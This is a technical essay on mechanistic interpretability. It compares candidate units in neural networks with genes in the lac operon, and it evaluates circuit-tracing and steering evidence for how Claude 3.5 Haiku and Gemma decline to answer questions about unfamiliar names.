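The Paris group could treat *i* as a unit years before anyone knew whether it made RNA or protein, because two kinds of experiment could distinguish it from *z* without any knowledge of what it did. Mapping, which measures how often two mutations stay together when chromosomes exchange DNA, placed the constitutive mutations close to *z* but outside it. Complementation puts two damaged DNA molecules in one cell. A cell with i⁻z⁺ on one molecule and i⁺z⁻ on the other is inducible because each molecule supplies what the other lacks, so the two mutations damage different units. If both mutations disable *z* instead, the cell usually has no working enzyme.

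Nobody has drawn such boundaries in a trained network, so researchers have to choose a unit before they can ablate it. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, experimenters can still read task variables from a population of neurons after leaving out every neuron that is selective for them, so a study of selective neurons alone would miss the information in the rest of the population.

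If a unit in a network worked like a gene, researchers could find it without knowing its role, remove it without damaging its neighbours, and find it again in an independent search.

### Neurons and attention heads

Neurons and attention heads are easy to identify because the architecture defines them, but a single function may not fit inside one of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a four-layer language model in which one head looks like a textbook previous-token head, with most of its attention on the token before the current one. Other heads in the same layer also attend strongly to recent tokens. When the researchers split the layer's weights into learned components, they found one pair that produces this behaviour across several heads. Removing one member of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other components of the same kind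 changed it very little. Ablating the textbook head would therefore remove only part of this mechanism, along with whatever else the head does.

The same function also ends up in different places in independent training runs. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithm for a task can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change.

Another problem with treating neurons as genes is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as a dense network approximating a much larger, untangled, sparse one.

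A small example shows what superposition does to ablation. Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later neurons read each feature by projecting the activity onto that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are 0, so the arrangement works as long as features rarely occur together. The table gives the readings of A, B and C, in that order.

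| Feature present | Intact | Neuron 1 set to 0 | Neuron 2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Zeroing the second neuron leaves A unchanged and makes B and C indistinguishable, so neither neuron is the unit for any one feature. Knowing a feature's direction only partly helps. Direction A lies along neuron 1, so removing everything along it is the same as zeroing that neuron, which also weakens B and C by a quarter. A cleaner ablation would subtract A's contribution only when A is present, but that requires working out which features are present on each input.

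### Features from sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders try to find units that could play the part of a gene. They learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation from a few of them, so a researcher can remove one feature by setting its coefficient to zero. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several.

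The features are often easy to interpret, but their number depends on the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature tends to split into narrower ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that 57 percent of the features in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times the size. A geneticist would not expect a finer search to split one gene into several, each active in slightly different cells.

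Another difficulty is that a transcoder replaces part of the network with something that has a different internal form. The same paper trained transcoders to preserve the model's final predictions, giving each the input it would receive in the original model. When every layer's transcoder received input containing the errors of earlier ones, the increase in prediction loss went from as little as 0.18 to around 3. Transcoders trained with those errors failed when tested on the original model's input. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so their features did not describe each layer separately.

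The researchers ran each method twice on the same model, with different random seeds, to see whether it would find the same units. They matched each unit from one run with the most similar unit from the other, then averaged the similarities. A similarity of 1 means that two units have the same direction.

| Unit | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
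| Cross-layer transcoder, trained to match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Weight component, direction it reads | 0.52 |
| Weight component, direction it writes | 0.48 |
| Weight component, both together | 0.28 |

The last row is necessarily lower, because the similarity of two such components is the product of their similarities in reading and writing. For comparison, untrained weight components scored about 0.13 on either direction alone and 0.01 on both together. All the methods therefore give somewhat repeatable results, and ordinary transcoders give the most repeatable. But a search can find the same units each time because its training objective leads to one answer, even if the network doesn't use those units. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that individual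 sparse-autoencoder features vary between runs while the subspaces they occupy recur, which suggests that the stable unit may be larger than a single feature.

### Components of the weights

Weight components come from a different line of work. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the argument that weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because training puts them there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few components as possible in use on any input. They also introduced the rule that unused components must be removable in any combination, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later built into training.

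The output must survive removing any combination of the unused components, not just all of them together, because the weaker test would accept a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training input, each built to reproduce the right output on that input alone, and for each input declares all the other components unused. Removing all the unused components together leaves the output intact, so the scheme passes the weaker test. It fails the stricter test because leaving some of them switched on would spoil the answer.

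The first version selected the most important components by estimating their effects from gradients. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) kept the same goals but reduced the computation required by using rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and by training a second network to predict which pieces are needed for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* added the search for damaging removals and applied the method to a whole language model of 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of 38,912 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in the text.

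Unlike dictionary features, these pieces rarely split as capacity grew. Across an eightfold range of capacity, the number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, and only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. The pieces also performed about equally well whether the researchers replaced one layer or all of them.

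The pieces are less separable than the definition requires. With only the needed pieces left in place, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. When an adversarial search chose which supposedly idle pieces to remove, the predictions moved by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 search steps, and by 40.2 after 320. The paper argues that complete robustness may be too much to require, because an adversary can combine faint interference from many idle pieces into a large disturbance that no ordinary experiment would produce. That is reasonable, but it means a piece is idle only relative to the ablations someone expects to perform.

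The paper also leaves open whether a single correct decomposition exists. Networks may be easy to train partly because many settings of their weights work equally well, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to decompose one set of weights.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Another approach starts with a variable that the network might compute and looks for the part of the network that holds it. Causal abstraction is the general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Its main test is the interchange intervention, the same swap between runs that Méloux and colleagues used to locate algorithms in their small networks.

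Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. On the inputs 1, 2, 3 the intermediate sum is 3, and on 4, 5, 6 it is 9. If researchers copy the sum from the second run into the first, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

Now suppose the network stores its intermediate results in two neurons:

*h*₁ = (*a* + *b*) + *c*

*h*₂ = (*a* + *b*) − *c*

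and outputs *h*₁. The first run gives (6, 0) and the second gives (15, 3). Copying *h*₁ changes the output to 15, and copying *h*₂ leaves it at 6, so neither neuron holds the sum. But the average of the two neurons is *a* + *b*, and half their difference is *c*. Copying the average while keeping the difference gives (12, 6), and the output is 12. The variable exists, but along a diagonal direction.

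Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by learning a rotation of the activity that maximises interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the original method, researchers had to choose how many dimensions each variable occupied, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this too. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a small network trained on a task about whether pairs of items match. DAS found that this network follows an intuitive algorithm exactly, which no assignment of the algorithm's variables to individual neurons would have revealed.

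Directions and subspaces are attractive as units because they can capture a variable wherever the network represents it. But the experimenter must name the variable before searching for its direction or subspace, whereas a geneticist can map a gene without knowing its role. The search also optimises the same effect that the experimenter later cites as evidence.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for this to go wrong. Patching along a direction *v* changes the activity in run B to

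*h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*

where *p*_A and *p*_B are the projections of the two runs' activity onto *v*, a vector of length one. The patch works as intended if *v* carries the variable and later layers use it. But *v* can acquire those two properties from two unrelated directions.

A component's activity might consist of two numbers. The first tracks the variable and is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output but is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Copying the whole component from A into B changes its activity from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the output stays the same because the second number is still 0.

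Now patch along the diagonal between the two directions. The projections differ by √2, and the patch gives

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1)

The patch sets the second number to 1, a value it has in neither run, and later layers respond. It has taken the difference between A and B from a number that later layers don't use and transferred it to one that is normally silent. A search that accepts any direction with the right effect could easily choose this diagonal. Similarly, a biologist who restores a cell's growth by forcing a silent gene on has not shown that the gene supports growth in ordinary cells.

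Feed-forward layers contain many disconnected directions that the search could find. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name-completion task and found a direction in one such layer that appeared to carry the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They found similar directions in a fact-recall task. This may explain why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store, because the edit could activate a dormant pathway.

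They also considered that the layer might contain two genuine pathways that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because their argument predicts such a direction in almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating components. They did report one success, a direction in the residual stream that carried the same position information and was supported by further experiments on the mechanism.

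Wu and colleagues accept Makelov and colleagues' mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues tested a direction by comparing its effect with the effect of only the part that later weights transmit. They count the direction as illusory if that part has a much smaller effect on its own. Wu and colleagues reply that the activity produced by real inputs will usually include components that later weights don't transmit, so a good direction can fail this test.

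They demonstrate this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third neuron carries the signal. Patching its value from a run with *x* = 5 into one with *x* = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching only the readable part of the same direction gives 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects the third neuron.

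The example's result depends on whether the readable part is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter, and say in a footnote that rescaling it, as the original code does, would make the discrepancy larger. But the calculation gives an output of 5 after rescaling, which removes the discrepancy. Rescaling still doesn't make the test useful in this network, because with a single output every direction then has the same readable part. The test would therefore also pass the diagonal between the first two neurons, which Makelov and colleagues regard as illusory. The example is too small to show how well the test works in a real layer.

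Wu and colleagues' empirical objection is stronger. In the feed-forward layers, the directions found for the name task had interchange intervention accuracies of 0 to 4.2 percent, although the model gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of about 85 percent in their own work on a larger model, and they interpret 4 percent as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how much a patch shifted the gap between the two names' scores, which can shift a lot without changing the answer. Neither group concludes that the feed-forward layer holds the position variable.

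Patching along a direction is therefore not enough to identify a unit. It also helps to ablate the whole component and to check whether the patched activity ever occurs on real inputs. Both checks expose the problem in the two-number example.

### When the map does the computing

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a network could store a variable in a more complicated way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can align any neural network with any algorithm.

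Swapping values between runs can appear to confirm that a hidden layer computes something it doesn't. Suppose a hidden layer stores copies of two input bits, *a* and *b*, and the next layer computes their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. We can test the claim that the hidden layer already contains the XOR by using a reversible map from (*a*, *b*) to (*a* XOR *b*, *a*). The map converts a run with bits 0, 0 to (0, 0) and a run with bits 1, 0 to (1, 1). Copying the supposed XOR value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0), and reversing the map gives the bits 0, 1. The next layer then outputs 1, as the claim predicts. Every such swap succeeds, even though the map computes the XOR and the hidden layer only stores the two bits.

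The usual defence is to keep the map linear, on the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. No linear readout of two bits gives their XOR, so the restriction blocks this example. But the restriction relies on that hypothesis, and a linear search will miss any variable the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, the theory doesn't determine how much complexity in the map is acceptable in exchange for accuracy.

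Interchange interventions are still useful despite this result. A simple map chosen in advance is unlikely to score high by accident, and researchers can run the same search on a network that cannot do the task to see how much the map achieves by itself. But the score alone cannot identify the units. A geneticist's map is less flexible, because its distances come from how often chromosomes recombine, and geneticists cannot adjust them to fit a preferred theory.

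### Training networks to have separable parts

Researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

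They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with the rest of the network mean-ablated. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with similar prediction loss. They were also necessary, since ablating only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

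The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal from that position, which determines the quote the model uses to close the string. The two neurons and the head's relevant channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so someone might be able to trace the mechanism without being told the task.

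Another circuit detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. When they tested this, the model made that error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues chose these circuits because they seemed simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, and some nodes with a clear meaning on one task responded to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that many of the surviving ones have a recognisable role, far more than in dense models.

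The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to extend to the strongest systems. They tried instead to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training translations between their activities. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These experiments show that a network can learn to work with nearly separable parts, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary network already has such parts.

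### Different circuits with one mechanism

Repeated searches can find circuits with different parts that perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model is given a sequence of unrelated words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and must supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

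The circuits looked specialised, since those from different bands shared fewer connections than those from the same band, but the gap was small. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 percent for two from different bands.

Bayat Makou and colleagues added each band's own connections to the core that all the circuits shared. Depending on the model, these additions helped with words from other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as with words from their own band. If the differences reflected separate mechanisms, connections found only with rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1 to 2 percent of the band-specific connections reappeared when the researchers repeated the extraction with new words from the same band. Connections found in most bands alone recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits'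 performance in every model except the smallest.

Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and almost to zero in the rest. All the circuits contain the shared core, so removing any of them removes the core too, and the loss of accuracy does not show that each circuit is indispensable. Ablation here tests the circuit as a whole and does not justify its exact boundary.

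The method can detect a difference in mechanism. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method found circuits that differed in structure and function. But the study defined circuits by connections between whole heads and layers, so it could have missed specialisation among features inside them.

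A common shortcut in scoring a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Méloux and colleagues had found many valid circuits in very small networks, and these results extend the problem to language models. They also suggest that the mechanism may be more stable than the list of its parts. Sun and Toneva's test for shared algorithms gave a similar result. On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, although the models in each family differed greatly in size. Between the two families, it was 0.13.

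### A complementation test for networks

A network version of the complementation test would start with two small cuts, P and Q, that each impair a behaviour. The experimenter would run two copies of the network and combine their signals. In the trans arrangement, one copy has P and the other has Q. In the cis arrangement, one copy has both cuts and the other is intact. If P and Q damage different units, the two arrangements should work equally well. If they damage the same unit, the trans arrangement has no intact copy of it and should do worse than the cis arrangement.

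Suppose inputs *a* and *b* are both 1, and P cuts off *a* while Q cuts off *b*. The table gives the sum of the two copies' outputs.

| Arrangement | One neuron: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) | Two neurons: ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans: P in one copy, Q in the other | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cis: P and Q in the same copy | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The test puts the cuts in one unit in the first network and in two units in the second. The difference between the rows equals the interaction between single and double ablations, so four ordinary runs would be enough in a case this simple. With two inputs to an OR gate, the difference changes sign because the trans arrangement does better. If everything between the cuts and the point of combination is linear, the rows are always equal and the test can't find a boundary.

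The hardest choice is where to combine the copies. In a diploid cell, repressor made from one DNA molecule reaches the operator on the other, so *i* and *z* complement each other although they belong to one pathway. Two separate cells, one i⁻ and one z⁻, would not share repressor. Combining two networks only at their final outputs is like keeping the cells separate, and could make a whole pathway look like a single unit. Combining them after every layer would divide any unit that spans several layers. In the string-closing circuit, combining the copies immediately after the two early neurons would make those neurons separate units, but combining them only after the attention head had used both might merge the neurons into one. Geneticists do not have to make this choice, because a protein folds before it mixes with the rest of the cell.

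The cuts also should not follow the boundaries of the proposed units, or the result would be circular. Each cut should remove a contribution without inserting a false signal, since a cut that disrupts the other copy would act like an i⁻ᵈ mutation, in which defective repressor disables the normal kind. The results should sort into groups. If cuts P and Q damage the same unit, and Q and R do too, then P and R should as well. Features in superposition might give a continuous range of overlaps with no clear groups, which would be evidence against gene-like units in that part of the network.

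The nine connections of the string-closing circuit form 36 pairs, few enough to test them all at several points of combination. Repeating the test in models trained from different starting points would show whether the same groups appear again.

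## A suppressed default answer in language models

When a language model lacks the facts to answer a question, it often invents an answer, so developers train models to decline such questions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, answers or declines. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they concluded that the model declines by default, and that recognising a familiar name turns this default off.

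In Haiku, a familiar name suppresses a group of "can't answer" features that would otherwise keep the model from answering. This is a double negative like the one in the *lac* switch, with the "can't answer" features corresponding to the repressor and the familiar name to the inducer.

Much of the evidence comes from two prompts. When the researchers asked for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku gave "Basketball" a probability of 99.9 percent. When they asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it gave 99.7 percent to "I", the first word of "I apologize". The default seems to depend on the conversational format, because Haiku named pickleball when given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue.

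### Building the attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they built a replacement model that uses these features instead of neurons. They added a fixed error term wherever the features failed to match the original activity, and kept the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

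Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, define the influence of feature *s* on feature *t* as

*A* = *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight between them on that prompt. The influences on *t* add up to its total input, and *t* becomes active if this input passes a threshold. An attribution graph shows these features and influences. The researchers work backwards from the output, discard whatever hardly affects it, and group features with similar roles by hand.

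In the Batkin graph, features related to sport promote naming a sport, but the can't-answer features promote an apology more strongly. The can't-answer features receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant, and from a group of "unknown name" features. In the Jordan graph, features for Michael Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, and both groups suppress the can't-answer features.

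The graphs leave out some things that matter for control. They show what information attention heads move between positions, but not why the heads attend where they do. The largest Haiku transcoder also had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. Error terms make up the difference on a given prompt, but nobody can trace their causes.

Suppressed features are another problem, because an attribution graph normally shows only active features. The can't-answer features are nearly inactive on the Jordan prompt, and the researchers knew to look for them because they had seen them on the Batkin prompt. Without a second prompt that activates the suppressed features, researchers can easily miss this kind of control.

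The replacement can also match Haiku on a prompt but respond differently when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in a smaller research model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by intervening on Haiku itself. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

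### Interventions on Haiku

The researchers multiplied the activity of each group of features by a given strength. A strength of −10×, for example, sets a feature to minus ten times its usual activity. The table gives the results that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for the two sports questions.

| Name in question | Features changed | Strength | Most likely next words |
|---|---|---|---|
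| Batkin | None | | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10× | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5× | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20× | Chess 88%, soccer 2%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20× | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, none 11% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20× | Continuations such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" 91% |
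| Jordan | Unknown name | +20× | Basketball 99%, football 0.4% |

The Batkin results fit the proposed circuit. Suppressing the can't-answer features made Haiku name a sport. Activating the known-answer features had the same effect and also reduced both the can't-answer and the unknown-name features to about a third of their usual activity or less.

The Jordan results are less clear. Activating the can't-answer features made an apology the most likely response, as expected from the circuit. Suppressing the known-answer features should also have restored the default apology, but it produced odd one-word answers. Some of these, such as "Underspecified", suggest uncertainty, although "Playoffs" doesn't. Activating the unknown-name features did not produce an apology at any strength that left the model's output coherent.

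Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. Haiku declined. When they activated the known-answer features at +5×, the model described Batson as a researcher but still would not give a title. At +15×, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle" about business ethics. The known-answer features are normally inactive on this prompt, so these multiples must refer to their activity on some other prompt.

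When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline to answer. The researchers suggest that Haiku had recognised Karpathy's name and suppressed the default without knowing an answer. But in one of the responses they show, Haiku goes on to correct the mistake and name a paper that Karpathy did co-write. Haiku therefore had some of the relevant knowledge, so this is a less clear example of a model recognising a name without knowing an answer.

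### Strong steering is not a null mutant

Steering a feature means multiplying its activity or adding a large amount of its direction. Steering at −20× is a larger change than removing the feature, which sets its activity to zero. If a feature contributes *A* to a later feature's input, multiplying its activity by *M* changes that input by (*M* − 1)*A*. Removing the feature (*M* = 0) therefore changes the input by −*A*, while steering it at −20× changes it by −21*A*.

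The extra strength can make a minor suppressor look like the main one. Suppose a can't-answer feature turns on when its input is above 0. On the Jordan prompt, it receives 5 from the conversation features and −6 from everything that suppresses it, for a total of −1. The known-answer features might supply all of the −6, or only −0.3 while other components supply the rest.

| Treatment of the known-answer features | They supply −6 | They supply −0.3 |
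|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1, off | −1, off |
| Set to zero | 5, on | −0.7, off |
| Steered at −20× | 125, on | 5.3, on |

Setting the known-answer features to zero shows whether the suppression depends on them, but steering them at −20× turns on the can't-answer feature whether or not it does. With the minor suppressor, the can't-answer feature's input ends up close to the 5 it would receive with no suppression, so the steered model could look quite natural.

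A transcoder feature also cannot be negative in normal use, just as a cell cannot contain fewer than zero repressors. Steering to a negative value therefore puts the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. This might explain the strange answers to the Jordan question, although an incomplete account of the circuit would explain them too.

Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to use negative multiples because setting features to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Redundancy among features could be one reason. Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that they needed strong interventions and had probably found only part of the circuit.

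Some of the intermediate measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The experiments hold attention fixed, and a feature's direct effect on the next one follows from known weights, so Ameisen and colleagues describe such effects as "nearly forced" to agree with the graph. When the experimenters raise the known-answer features, the can't-answer features fall partly because of a direct effect of this kind. The change in Haiku's answer is better evidence because it depends on later processing that the experimenters did not set.

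### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma

Before Anthropic's study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, using facts from the database Wikidata. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

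They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. They scored each known-entity feature by the fraction of known names on which it was active minus the fraction of unknown names. For each feature, they took the lowest score across the four types of entity, then chose the feature with the highest of these, which favoured features that worked for every type. One of the chosen features responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the features that best separated known from unknown names appeared around layer 9.

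Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect how often the 2-billion-parameter chat model declines to answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a feature's direction to the residual stream, at about twice the stream's usual size. For comparison, they did the same with ten random features. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction reduced declining only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

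They came closer to making a null mutant by editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. If **d** is that direction, with length one, they changed each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream to

*W* − *W***d**ᵀ**d**

This edit adds no unusually large signal. The edited model declined far less often, which is good evidence that the direction normally contributes to declining. But the edit removes everything the model writes along that direction, including parts of other features that overlap with it. Removing the known-entity direction in the same way would have tested whether the model then declines questions about familiar names.

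Ferrando and colleagues also found that the features affect attention. Some heads retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and they normally attend more to familiar names. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even when the name was familiar, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore both make the model more likely to decline and weaken its retrieval of the answer. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small similarly work by changing where later heads attend.

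The interventions described in *Circuit Tracing* could not detect this route because they held attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to include the causes of attention patterns in attribution graphs.

The results were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma 2 features came from the base model, but they affected whether the chat model declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected an existing detector of unfamiliar names to this new behaviour.

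### Later replications

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature distinguished known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance. But steering that feature alone did not make the model better at choosing when to decline.

Ablating 200 features together had a much larger effect than ablating 200 random ones. When Vicentino checked the answers for known entities, the share of incorrect answers had risen from 62 to 77 percent, and the share of correct answers had fallen from 8 percent to zero. If the remaining responses were mostly refusals, the model also declined less often. But it lost its few correct answers, whereas a *lacI* null mutant still makes working beta-galactosidase. The result does not look like the clean removal of a default, although the size of the effect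 alone could easily have passed for a successful replication. The very low starting accuracy makes it hard to tell how much the ablation damaged the model's knowledge.

This problem could affect the Haiku results too. Haiku had no correct answer to give about Michael Batkin, so when it named chess, the intervention may have only released its ordinary attempt to answer, or may have damaged that attempt as well. Suppressing the can't-answer features on questions that Haiku can answer would help distinguish these possibilities. If the features only keep Haiku from answering, its answers should stay correct.

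Other work also suggests caution with strong steering. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an independent follow-up, extended the experiments to Arabic. At three times normal strength or more, the model began to produce German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features on multiple-choice questions at three strengths. Among 8,256 pairs of selected features and questions, the effect grew steadily with strength in only 51.8 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for random features. A strong intervention may therefore do something different from a weaker one, so it is unsafe to infer from it what a feature does at normal strength.

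Replications of the tracing method have been more encouraging, but they do not establish how Haiku declines to answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* found interesting structure in how GPT-2 compares numbers, and hints that the replacement model may divide up the computation differently. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published further replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

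### Scoring the circuit against the lac tests

The strongest version of the claim is that familiar names activate the known-answer features, and these switch off the can't-answer features, which would otherwise keep the model from answering. The table compares the evidence with the experiments that established the *lac* switch. It uses Gemma's unknown-entity feature in place of Haiku's can't-answer features where the effects are similar, although Gemma's feature is probably closer to Haiku's unknown-name group.

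| Test | *lac* counterpart | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the can't-answer features | *lacI* null mutant | Haiku steered at −10×; Gemma with the unknown-entity direction removed from its weights | Approximated, more closely in Gemma |
| Clamp the can't-answer features on | iˢ | Haiku steered at +20×; Gemma steered along the unknown-entity direction | Approximated |
| Remove the known-answer features | Withdrawal of the inducer | Haiku steered at −20× | Approximated, with an unclear result |
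| Restore the known-answer features from another run | Mating experiment of 1959 | Haiku steered at +5× | Approximated |
| Cut one connection | *lacO*ᶜ | None | Missing |
| Combine two interventions | iˢ with *lacO*ᶜ | None | Missing |
| Connect the target to a different control | Fusion with the purine genes | None | Missing |

A stricter restoration test would copy the known-answer features' exact values from the Jordan run into the Batkin run. Ferrando and colleagues copied normal values between runs with known and unknown entities, but they copied whole residual streams and head outputs, and they measured whether the model recovered facts, not whether it declined to answer. Their experiment therefore shows where the model carries information about an entity, but it does not isolate the feature that might control declining.

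Cutting the connection from the can't-answer features to the output would be the closest match to *lacO*ᶜ. If Haiku then named a sport for Batkin while the can't-answer features stayed fully active, it would mean that those features act through that connection. Cutting the connection from the known-answer features to the can't-answer features would be more like *i*ˢ, since a familiar name would no longer turn off the default. Steering a feature changes everything it influences, so steering cannot replace either test.

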